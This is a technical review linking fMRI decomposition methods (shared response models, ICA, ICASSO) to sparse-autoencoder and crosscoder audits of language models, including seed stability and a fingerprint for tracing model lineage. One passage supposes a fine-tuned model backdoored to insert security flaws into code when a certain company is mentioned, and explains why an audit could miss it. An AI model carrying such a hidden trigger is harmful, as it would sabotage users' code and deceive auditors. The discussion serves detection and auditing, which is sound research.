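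Adding a new person is easy because the analyst keeps $S$ fixed and estimates only that person's maps. This resembles the second stage of dual regression without the first. Chen and colleagues used this for a stricter version of the film test. They learned the shared response from the other subjects' scans for half of the film, fitted the test subject's maps to it, and then tried to locate 18-second segments from the other half. Across three data sets, the shared response model did better than anatomical alignment, PCA, ICA and hyperalignment.

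The model does not take voxel locations into account, so a feature may combine voxels from opposite ends of the brain. *A Searchlight Factor Model Approach for Locating Shared Information in Multi-Subject fMRI (2016)* therefore describes a version that preserves locality. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing one region at a time.

### What remains after subtracting the shared response

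Researchers who want to find differences between people can subtract the shared response and examine the rest. Chen and colleagues tried this on 40 people who had listened to a 15-minute story with two possible interpretations. Before the scan, half had received information that favoured one interpretation, and half information that favoured the other. Both groups understood the story equally well but interpreted it differently.

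A classifier trained on the original scans could tell which group a new listener belonged to 72% of the time. Its accuracy was 54%, close to chance, when it used only the response shared by all the listeners, and 70% when that response was subtracted from the scans. The researchers then fitted a second shared response within each group, to separate what the group had in common from what was specific to each listener. Keeping only the part the group had in common raised accuracy to 82%. Neither step improved accuracy on its own. The improvement amounts to about four listeners out of 40, and the researchers tuned the number of features in both steps, so 82% may be an overestimate.

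With PCA or ICA in place of the shared response model, the supposedly shared part identified the group about 70% of the time, and subtracting it reduced accuracy to chance. This is probably because the methods constrain the maps differently. PCA requires orthonormal columns only for the stack of everyone's maps, so a component can have large weights in one group and almost none in the other. The shared response model requires them for each person separately, so a response found in only one group fits badly and mostly stays in the residual. A crosscoder resembles PCA here, since a difference between models can enter the dictionary as an exclusive feature. An auditor would therefore need to examine both the dictionary and the part the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

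Alignment can also make the remaining differences between people easier to measure. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues report in a later review, *Hyperalignment* (2020), that people differ much less after hyperalignment, but the remaining differences are more consistent from one set of scans to another in 82% of the small patches of cortex tested. They attribute the improvement to fine-scale patterns that misalignment would otherwise obscure. The differences also predicted general intelligence better after hyperalignment.

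### One space with many possible axes

None of these tests depends on which features the model finds, only on the space that the features span. Let $Q$ be any $k \times k$ orthogonal matrix. Replacing $S$ with $QS$ and every $W_i$ with $W_iQ^{\top}$ gives

$$(W_iQ^{\top})(QS) = W_iS$$

and the new maps are still orthonormal, because $(W_iQ^{\top})^{\top}(W_iQ^{\top}) = QQ^{\top} = I$. The fit is exactly the same for every subject.

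Suppose one shared time course, $s_1$, rises when a face is on the screen, and another, $s_2$, rises when a house is. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The first new feature rises for both faces and houses, and the second rises for faces and falls for houses. The rotation preserves distances between moments, so a search for the nearest film segment returns the same answer. High accuracy in such a search is therefore evidence for the shared space, but not evidence that its individual axes are meaningful.

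Haxby and colleagues accept this, and sometimes choose the axes themselves. They defined one axis as the contrast between responses to faces and to objects, and its map closely matched each person's known face-selective area. But according to their 2020 review, this axis accounts for only 7% of the variance in responses to the film, compared with 22% for the first principal component.

Chen and colleagues point out that the rotational ambiguity is harmless as long as everyone uses the same model. To compare models fitted separately to two groups of people, they first had to find the rotation that best matched one model to the other. An auditor has more reason to care about the ambiguity, because labelling a feature "flattery" or "deception" assigns a meaning to a particular axis.

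One remedy is to require the shared time courses to be uncorrelated and to have different variances. Richard, Gresele and colleagues prove in *Modeling Shared Responses in Neuroimaging Studies through MultiView ICA* (2020) that the original shared response model has no unique solution and that this version has one, apart from signs. But the unique solution can still be wrong. Suppose the face and house time courses have unit variance and correlate at 0.5, with orthonormal maps. The only uncorrelated axes are the sum and the difference above, with variances of 1.5 and 0.5. The model always returns these two axes, and neither is one of the original responses.

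### Conditions for a unique answer

ICA removes the rotation by assuming that the sources are independent. The standard theorem goes back to *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994). Suppose that $x = As$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and the sources in $s$ are independent. If at most one source is Gaussian (its values follow a bell curve), the data determine $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns.

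Two Gaussian sources can't be uniquely recovered because their joint distribution, once both have unit variance, is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud doesn't change it, so the rotated sources are just as independent as the original ones. This can't happen with a single Gaussian source, because there is no second one to rotate it with. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* recounts that Comon's proof relied on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem for the other sources. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. A second set of independent components would consist of such sums, so each non-Gaussian source can appear in only one of them. The second set can therefore differ from the original sources only in order and scale.

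The theorem assumes that the sources are independent. When brain networks overlap, ICA's maps may be unique but still misplace the overlap, as Bijsterbosch and colleagues found.

With several data sets, even Gaussian sources can have a unique solution. Anderson, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Vector Analysis*, generalise the ICA conditions to IVA, which allows matching components to depend on each other across subjects. For example, two people might each have two Gaussian components, with their versions of the first correlating at 0.9 and their versions of the second at 0.5. If an analyst rotates both people's components by 45 degrees, each new component correlates at 0.7 with its counterpart, but the first new component in one person also correlates at 0.2 with the second in the other. IVA doesn't allow that, so it can reject the rotation. If both original correlations had been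 0.7, the unwanted correlation would have been zero and IVA could not have detected the rotation.

Anderson and colleagues also give conditions under which the components come out in the same order in every data set. This too requires dependence between people's components, because a component in one person can't be matched from the data if it is unrelated to every component in the other.

MultiView ICA, the method that Richard and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies these ideas to a common stimulus. At each moment, subject $i$'s data are

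$$x_i = A_i(s + n_i)$$

Here $s$ holds the shared sources, $A_i$ is the subject's own invertible mixing matrix, and $n_i$ is Gaussian noise with the same variance for every source and subject. Because the noise is inside the parentheses, it represents how a person's response differs from the group's as well as measurement error. Putting the noise there also gives the likelihood a simple formula, which makes the model much easier to fit.

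If the sources are independent and none is Gaussian, the mixing matrices are unique apart from an order and scale common to all subjects. To prove this, Richard and colleagues first apply Comon's theorem to each person separately, which leaves an order and scale that could differ from person to person. They then subtract one person's sources from another's. Under the true model, the shared part cancels and only Gaussian noise remains. If the two people had different orders or scales, some of the non-Gaussian sources would also remain and the difference couldn't be Gaussian, so the orders and scales must agree.

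Tests of the method used four fMRI data sets, in which between 11 and 19 people followed films, video clips or an audio story. The method located film segments considerably more accurately than the shared response model and several forms of group ICA. It was also at least as good as the alternatives at predicting a person's scans for part of the stimulus when that person's responses to that part had been left out of the training data. These results support the model, but like the earlier tests they don't directly check whether the individual sources are right.

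Their analysis also used the shared response model first, to reduce each scan to a few dimensions, then MultiView ICA to separate the sources. The uniqueness proof covers only the second step. That step can't recover a response lost in the first, just as group ICA can't recover what its first PCA discards.

In Shared ICA, the noise variance can differ between people and between components. Richard, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging*, prove that with at least three subjects, the solution is unique up to order and sign even if every source is Gaussian, provided that no two Gaussian sources have the same list of noise variances across the subjects. This condition is necessary because if two Gaussian sources have matching variances in every subject, rotating the pair leaves all the covariances unchanged. With two subjects, their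 proof needs stronger assumptions, which would matter for an audit because audits often compare only two models.

An algorithm can fail to find a solution even when theory shows that the solution is unique. Suppose two sources have noise variances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in three people, but in a different order for each source. The solution is unique, yet a common method for fitting Gaussian sources can't separate them, because it depends on a quantity that ignores the order. Even when that quantity differs slightly between the sources, small sampling errors can mix them completely. An extra step that searches for the right rotation corrects this. In simulations where half the sources were Gaussian and half were not, only the version of Shared ICA that uses both non-Gaussianity and differences in noise between people separated them reliably.

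For Gaussian sources, Shared ICA weights each person's estimate by the inverse of their noise variance. If the variances for one component are 0.25, 0.25 and 4, the first two people each get 16 times the weight of the third. Someone who responds differently therefore has less effect on the estimate of the shared response. A large variance can help identify such people, but it could also come from a noisy scan. Repeating the film would help distinguish the two causes.

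These theorems assume no more sources than measurements, so they don't apply directly to crosscoders, which usually have many more features than a model has hidden units. Sparse activations are far from Gaussian, and an arbitrary rotation would make them less sparse and often negative, so a crosscoder can't be rotated freely the way the shared response model can. The next section discusses whether sparsity is enough to make such a large dictionary unique.

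### What the stimulus leaves out

A common stimulus can align only the responses that it evokes. Haxby and colleagues showed this in 2011 by testing rotations computed from still pictures on responses to a film. Rotations from pictures of faces and objects identified 17.6% of film segments, compared with 65.8% for rotations from the film in the same people. Rotations from animal pictures identified 28.3%, compared with 74.9% for rotations from the film. However, the rotations from animal pictures were better for recognising those pictures, with 76.2% accuracy against 68.0% for rotations from the film.

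The rotation formula helps explain this. In directions where the stimulus evokes no common response, the singular values of $Y_i^{\top}M$ are close to zero, so noise determines the rotation. The average responses to seven categories can differ in at most six independent directions, whereas full accuracy on the film test required about 35 dimensions. Classification across people was most accurate when the rotations were computed from most of the film, about 85 minutes.

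The film or story doesn't have to include everything the analyst will later study. Haxby and colleagues removed every scene with a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the 30 seconds after it, and recomputed the rotations. Recognition of the animal pictures hardly changed, falling from 67.6% to 67.1%. The remaining scenes presumably evoked the patterns that combine to form a response to an animal.

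Aligning two brains is easier than finding every difference between them. A film without dogs may be enough to map one person's response to dogs onto another's, but it wouldn't reveal that one of them is afraid of dogs unless the fear also affected responses to something in the film. In the experiment with the ambiguous story, the groups differed because of what they had learned about that story, so an unrelated story would probably not have separated them.

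Another version of hyperalignment needs no common stimulus, because it matches voxels by their connections to the rest of the brain. Haxby and colleagues' 2020 review reports that it raised the accuracy of identifying film segments within small patches of cortex from 1.0% to 10.4%, while the usual version reached 13.7%. It works on people at rest, but nobody knows exactly which brain states a resting scan covers. It also requires matching target regions across brains. According to the review, its general validity for aligning responses to other stimuli is not yet established.

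Researchers have also aligned language models by rotation. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, took three models trained separately on English, French and Chinese, and gave each *The Little Prince* in its own language. They learned a rotation between each pair of models from 825 sentences and tested it on the rest. The rotated representations correlated at 0.115 on average and 0.154 in the best layers, relative to a baseline from untrained models. So the models share some structure. The low correlations may reflect real differences between the models, or one short book may be too little text to determine a rotation in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

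The choice of text limits a crosscoder in the same way. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to insert a security flaw into its code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. If the audit's text never mentions the company, and the original and fine-tuned models have the same activations on all other text, the crosscoder receives two identical sets of data, so comparing decoder vectors cannot reveal the change. Adding a few relevant prompts may not be enough, because a feature active on 100 tokens out of 100 million barely affects the training error. The change may be easier to detect if it also affects activations on related text, such as prompts about other companies or security, much as the film without animals still helped to align responses to animals.

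Comparing internals therefore still requires some idea of what to look for. The auditor has to choose text that activates whatever produces the behaviour, though they don't have to recognise the behaviour in the model's answers. For example, Anthropic's choice of prompts for the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reflected a guess about the kind of situation in which a change would matter.

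## Repeating the decomposition: clustered ICA runs and sparse autoencoders from different seeds

Two runs of ICA on the same scans can return different components, even when a theorem guarantees a unique answer. Most ICA programs start from random numbers and improve them step by step, so the result can depend on the starting numbers. SAE training also starts from random weights. In both fields, researchers have measured the effect of the random start by repeating the decomposition and checking which components reappear.

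### Clustering many runs of ICA

Brain-imaging researchers often do this with ICASSO, software that Himberg and Hyvärinen introduced in *Icasso* (2003) and applied to fMRI with Esposito a year later. They describe several reasons a component can be unreliable. The program may get stuck on a poor solution. Real data never follow the ICA model exactly, so several solutions may be equally good. Even if the model is right, a short recording brings sampling error. Rerunning ICA from different random starting points reveals poor or competing solutions. Bootstrapping, which reruns ICA on random samples drawn from the data with replacement, reveals sampling error.

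ICASSO pools the components from all the runs. An example in Aalto University's *Icasso documentation* has 50 runs with 15 components each, which makes 750 estimates. For every pair of estimates, the software computes the absolute value of their correlation, $|r_{ij}|$, because the sign of a component is arbitrary. It then merges similar estimates into clusters, by default as many as the data have dimensions after PCA. Each cluster $C_m$ gets a score:

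$$I_q(C_m)=\frac{1}{|C_m|^2}\sum_{i,j\in C_m}|r_{ij}|-\frac{1}{|C_m|\,|C_{-m}|}\sum_{i\in C_m}\sum_{j\in C_{-m}}|r_{ij}|$$

Here $C_{-m}$ contains all the estimates outside the cluster. The score is the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity between the cluster and the estimates outside it. It equals 1 if every run returns the same component and no other estimate resembles it. ICASSO represents each cluster by its centrotype, the estimate most similar to the others in the cluster. Himberg and Hyvärinen consider the centrotype more reliable than the result of any single run.

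A cluster can score fairly high even when the runs disagree a lot. Suppose ICA extracts 20 components in each of ten runs, and 18 of them are always the same. The other two are $s_1$ and $s_2$ in half of the runs, and $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ in the other half. Each rotated component has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each original, so ICASSO groups five originals with five rotated versions. The average similarity inside such a cluster is 0.85. The average similarity between its members and the components outside it is only 0.02, because most of those are copies of the 18 unrelated components. The score is the difference, 0.83. If the analysis had only these two components, the score would be 0.50. In both cases, all ten runs find the same plane containing the two components and disagree only on the axes within it.

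Researchers who use ICASSO for fMRI can keep the centrotypes of the compact clusters and treat the remaining components with suspicion. In a group analysis, the centrotypes can serve as the group maps for back-reconstruction. Researchers also often use stability to choose the model order, although a component's map and time course can differ in stability.

But stable components do not always come from the brain. Himberg and Hyvärinen tested ICASSO on a two-minute recording of the magnetic fields around one person's head. Of the 20 clusters, the two most stable came from eye movements, the third from the heartbeat, and the seventh from a digital watch. Himberg and Hyvärinen had no explanation for the fourth, although it was stable in every repetition.

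Repetition also can't reveal an error that occurs in every run. Random restarts leave the data, the PCA reduction and the model order unchanged. If the first PCA discards a weak network, no restart will find it. If two networks overlap, as in the simulations by Bijsterbosch and colleagues, ICA removes the overlap from the maps each time, and the wrong maps can have stability scores close to 1. When the model order is too high, group ICA makes duplicates of a moving network, and these could also recur in every run.

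Repeating ICA on different data is a stricter test than restarting it on the same data. Hyvärinen's *ISCTEST* code compares separate ICA results from several people, or from several segments of one person's scan, and finds the components that recur more consistently than chance would predict. This can expose a component that depends on one person's movements, even if that component might reappear every time ICA is restarted on pooled data. It still can't detect a bias that affects everyone's scan in the same way.

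### When a large dictionary has only one solution

The ICA theorem in the previous section doesn't cover dictionaries with more features than hidden units, where infinitely many combinations of features produce the same activations and only sparsity can single one out.

Hillar and Sommer proved that sparsity can be enough. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that urges interpretability researchers to make consistent features a priority, adapt their result to SAEs. Suppose that at most $k$ features are active on any token. The dictionary must meet the spark condition, under which two different combinations of at most $k$ features never produce the same activations. Equivalently, any $2k$ decoder vectors are linearly independent. For a dictionary of $F$ features, the theorem says that there is a set of

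$$n = k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

sparse combinations that settles the matter. If the data contain the activations these produce, any two dictionaries that meet the condition and reproduce the data exactly, with at most $k$ active features each time, are identical apart from order and scale.

A small example shows why the data have to be so varied. Suppose every activation vector is the sum of one of three colour vectors and one of three shape vectors, always at full strength. Adding a small vector $v$ to every colour and subtracting it from every shape leaves all nine sums unchanged. The original and shifted dictionaries are different, but both fit perfectly with two active features and can meet the spark condition. If the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, the shifted dictionary would no longer fit.

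For 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, the formula gives about $10^{363}$ combinations. That many are sufficient but may not be necessary. Song and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 16 features with three active at a time, for which the formula gives 940,800. With only 50,000 samples, TopK SAEs recovered the true decoder vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

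Real SAEs don't meet the theorem's other conditions either. They leave some of the activations unexplained, and their training can stop at one of many local optima. Paulo and Belrose attribute the features' dependence on the seed to these local optima. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE encourages the properties that the theorem needs. That makes the high consistency in their simulation less surprising, but it doesn't guarantee the same for a language model. ICA with 20 components also has local optima, but it has far fewer directions to find and doesn't involve choosing among infinitely many codes for each activation.

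Uniqueness also holds only for a given dictionary size and sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, so two are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and then only one is active. The larger dictionary is sparser, so training favours it, although most people would call the six features more basic.

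### What changes with the seed, the size and the data

Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% for Llama 3 8B depends on a strict definition of a shared feature. They pair the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% of 32,768 features met this standard. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

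Some of the unmatched features have a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where the feature was active with 86.5% accuracy. Yet its closest match from the other seed had a similarity of only 0.10. A convincing label therefore doesn't show that a second run would find the feature again.

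Song and colleagues are more optimistic. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs. But an average can hide features with no real counterpart, and in one comparison about 17% of the matched pairs had a similarity below 0.58. The rarest features, active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million, averaged 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common.

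Song and colleagues also found TopK more consistent than the older ReLU design, which limits activity with a penalty on the sum of the activations. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues in the study described below. Differences in measurement and tuning may explain much of the disagreement. Song and colleagues averaged over all features, and their ReLU SAEs had many that were hardly ever active, which pulled the average down. They also chose each design's settings to maximise consistency, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs at similar levels of sparsity. So an auditor can't assume a design is stable just because another study found it so.

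Dictionaries from two runs can agree poorly with each other even when each has a good match for every true feature. In another simulation, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with twice as many features as the true dictionary. The learned features matched the true ones at 0.95 on average, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The spare features can lower the agreement because they may point in different directions in each run.

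Changing the size of the dictionary also creates differences. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and transferred features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some transfers reduced the reconstruction error by adding information the smaller SAE lacked, while others increased it by duplicating what the smaller SAE already had. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

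Larger SAEs also combine concepts that smaller ones keep apart. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first, and it broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the labels of such parts picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the breakdown is incomplete. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete list of basic features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

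The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, an SAE using a variant of TopK already reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2 2B nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the individual features would stay the same with more training data.

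### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Two or three runs can show that features differ, but they give only a rough idea of how often any one feature reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. They trained all 96 on the same billion tokens in the same order and varied only the starting weights.

For every feature in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If $d_i$ is the feature's decoder vector and $d_j^{(s)}$ is the $j$th decoder vector in run $s$, both of length one, its reappearance rate is

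$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\; d_i\cdot d_j^{(s)}\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The average rate was about 0.75. It isn't directly comparable to the 42% for Pythia, because the model, layer and dictionary size differ, and here only the decoder vectors have to match. Requiring one-to-one pairs hardly changed which features matched.

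The researchers call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The paper gives two sets of figures for this layer, with 45% or 52% of features stable and 8% or 10% unstable. The rest fall in between. A comparison of several SAE designs on the same layer shows that stability tends to come at the expense of reconstruction:

| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
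|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The share also varied a lot between models and layers. With 16,384 features, it was 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2 and 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. In one layer of Pythia 160M with 65,536 features, it was 47%.

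To test whether unstable features matter, the researchers removed random sets of stable and unstable features. They removed four times as many unstable features because these are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Even so, removing stable features did much more harm to the reconstruction and to the model's prediction of the next token. Unstable features also tend to respond to how words are spelled. In labels generated by a language model, "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% and 32%, respectively.

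This is good evidence that unstable features add little on ordinary text, but weaker evidence that an auditor can ignore them. A very rare feature barely affects these averages, even if it controls what the model does when it is active.

The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. They call this a dead-salmon baseline, after an fMRI experiment in which a standard analysis appeared to find brain activity in a dead fish. Few features were stable, as one would hope. Yet many of the features received labels that predicted their activity well, so checking the labels alone would not have revealed that the model was untrained.

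### Stable subspaces and a rebuilt dictionary

An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one of many ways to divide up a region of activation space that every run finds. The ICA example with two rotated components is of the second kind, since their plane never changes. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such regions by comparing the subspaces that the unstable decoder vectors span. Let $U_r$ hold the $r$ directions that best summarise these vectors in one run, and let $X_s$ hold the unstable decoder vectors of another run. The share of $X_s$ that lies in the first run's subspace is

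$$\frac{\lVert U_rU_r^{\top}X_s\rVert^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert^2}$$

Directions from one run captured the other run's unstable vectors almost as well as the other run's own best directions did. The subspace therefore recurred across runs, even though the individual features rarely did.

The larger the subspace, the less impressive this result is. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and by the researchers' measure the unstable vectors effectively occupy around 450 to 500 of them. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of an average vector. The researchers found stronger support by training a classifier to tell unstable decoder vectors from the rest in one run. It worked about as well on another run, so unstable features lie in recognisable parts of the space.

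A simulation shows how this can happen. The true dictionary had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty features pointed in general directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply here because, with eight active features, it requires every set of 16 decoder vectors to be linearly independent, and any three vectors in a plane are dependent. Gerasimov and colleagues say the simulation demonstrates a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

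A change of axes can also go undetected at the threshold of 0.7. If one run finds two perpendicular directions and another finds the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, each direction has a similarity of 0.71 with its nearest counterpart, so both features would count as having reappeared even though neither did. The main patterns held when the researchers varied the threshold, but the number of features counted as stable depends on it.

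Gerasimov and colleagues also used the 96 runs to build a new dictionary. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. On standard tests, its features were slightly easier to label but slightly less precise for removing a chosen concept. During the brief training, some features drifted back toward less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

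This resembles ICASSO, which also builds its result from components that recur across many runs. But ICASSO still reports loose clusters, with their low scores, while the rebuilt dictionary leaves out features that rarely reappear. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour might need one of the omitted features.

### Stability in an audit

All of these seed experiments used SAEs trained on a single model, so their percentages may not apply to crosscoders. The method would work for crosscoders with one addition, because an auditor often cares most about which features are exclusive to one model. A feature might reappear in every run but be exclusive to the new model in only half of them. An audit that reports an exclusive feature should therefore include how often the feature reappeared and how often it was exclusive when it did.

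Few auditors could train 96 crosscoders, and a handful gives only a rough estimate. A feature that reappears in 75% of runs has a 24% chance of appearing in all of five further runs, so five matches don't establish that it is stable. Reporting the similarities as well as the number of matches would show which cases are borderline. Stability varies so much between layers and dictionary sizes that the auditor would have to measure it for the crosscoder in use.

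If an exclusive feature does not recur in another run, the auditor can check whether the subspace spanned by the exclusive features does. To do this, the auditor collects the decoder vectors of these features from each run and measures how much of one run's set lies in the subspace from another. For a subspace of $r$ dimensions in a model with $h$ hidden units, the result should be well above $r/h$, the share that a random subspace would capture. A recurring subspace would be evidence that the new model differs from the old one in that subspace, even if it doesn't justify labeling any single feature. The auditor could then read the text on which the new model's activations in that subspace are strongest.

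As with ICA, agreement between runs can't reveal what all of them miss, such as a behaviour that the training text never triggers.

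## An fMRI method used to trace the origin of language models

Researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an have applied ICA to language models much as others apply it to brain scans, treating hidden units as voxels and tokens as time points. They call the resulting components functional networks, after the networks of brain regions that fluctuate together. Their most ambitious aim is to judge whether one model derives from another, for example because a developer copied an open model and presented it as original.

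### Hidden units as voxels

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) joined the activations from 100 text samples end to end and ran ICA to get ten networks. They then applied a threshold to the weights to find each network's main units, often a few dozen of the 9,216 they recorded in GPT-2.

The paper tested whether these units mattered by masking them, or switching off their output. GPT-2 normally sorted 86% of news articles into the right topic. Masking all ten networks, which together contain less than 2% of the units, reduced this to 56%, and masking the 36 units of a single network reduced it to 57%. Masking a random 15% of units left it at 85%. Two larger models scored close to zero on most tasks when their networks were masked.

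The units clearly matter, but the experiment doesn't show that ICA found groups that work together. The sum of a unit's squared weights over all components equals the part of its variance that the decomposition keeps. A threshold on the weights therefore tends to select units whose output varies a lot, and masking these would probably do more harm than masking random ones, even if the researchers had chosen them without ICA. A better control would mask equally variable units chosen without ICA.

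That study used a general-purpose ICA algorithm. In *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), the group switched to CanICA, an ICA method from fMRI. They shrank models by keeping the units that belonged to functional networks, and this worked about as well as the best competing method. They had to decompose each layer separately because a model with 7 billion parameters can have millions of units, while fMRI analyses usually involve fewer than 100,000 voxels.

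*CanICA* (Varoquaux, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2009) describes a method that looks for patterns that recur across subjects before ICA splits them into components. The method gives each subject's patterns equal strength, so that a strong artefact in one person can't outweigh a weaker signal that everyone shares. It then stacks the patterns and decomposes the stack. With nine subjects, a pattern that all of them share gets a singular value of 3, the square root of nine, while a pattern unique to one subject gets a value of 1.

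Noise from different people also overlaps a little by chance. To measure how much, *A group model for stable multi-subject ICA on fMRI datasets* (2010) draws patterns from each subject's noise, runs the same decomposition on them, and records the largest value. Doing this many times gives a null distribution, which shows how large that value can get from noise alone. Only patterns with values above the upper end of this distribution count as shared.

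### How the fingerprint works

The Functional Network Fingerprint, which Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) introduced in *FNF*, compares two models that have read the same 10 samples of Wikipedia text. CanICA decomposes the output of one block of layers into 64 networks for each model. A fixed threshold turns each network's map into a mask, a list of its main units, and the average activation of those units at each token is the network's time course. Let $a_i^{(n)}$ be the time course of network $i$ in the first model on sample $n$, and $b_j^{(n)}$ that of network $j$ in the second. The researchers compute

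$$\bar\rho_{ij}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{n=1}^{10}\text{Spearman}\big(a_i^{(n)},\,b_j^{(n)}\big)$$

for all $64\times 64 = 4{,}096$ pairs. (Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it measures whether two time courses rise and fall together.) The largest of these values is the score.

CanICA is a group method, but the "subjects" here are ten text samples read by one model, not different models. Each model gets its own dictionary, and the dictionaries are matched afterwards, a step that a shared dictionary is meant to avoid. Splitting does less harm here than usual because one good match is enough for a high score. But the score then ignores the other 63 networks and doesn't measure how the models differ.

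Matching by activity has an advantage over comparing weights directly. Someone can disguise a copied model from a weight comparison by shuffling its hidden units, which doesn't change its output. In Liu and colleagues' tests of activity matching, shuffled copies still scored above 0.99 against the originals.

The paper compares the fingerprint with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. CKA equals 1 if the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale.

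| Models compared | Relationship | Fingerprint | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | Fine-tuned | 0.949 | 0.988 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version | Fine-tuned | 0.958 | 0.923 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna | Common ancestor, 370 million further tokens | 0.596 | 0.740 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and CodeLlama | Common ancestor, 500 billion further tokens | 0.918 | 0.883 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma | Common ancestor, 700 billion further tokens | 0.833 | 0.970 |
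| LLaMA2-7B-chat and a pruned copy | Half the parameters removed | 0.501 | 0.277 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | Copied and extended with more layers | 0.574 | 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | Same family | 0.537 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family | 0.465 | 0.683 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | Unrelated | 0.302 | 0.367 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA | Unrelated | 0.206 | 0.416 |
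| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | Unrelated | 0.377 | 0.794 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B | Unrelated | 0.256 | 0.857 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and ChatGLM3-6B | Unrelated | 0.173 | 0.684 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B | Unrelated | 0.322 | 0.907 |

Every related pair has a higher fingerprint score than every unrelated pair, whereas the CKA values of the two groups overlap heavily. But the fingerprint scores don't track the amount of retraining. Of the three LLaMA2 descendants in the table, Vicuna had by far the least further training, yet it scores lowest. The paper also gives two scores for the pair LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma on the same source of text, 0.833 and 0.872, so differences in the second decimal place mean little.

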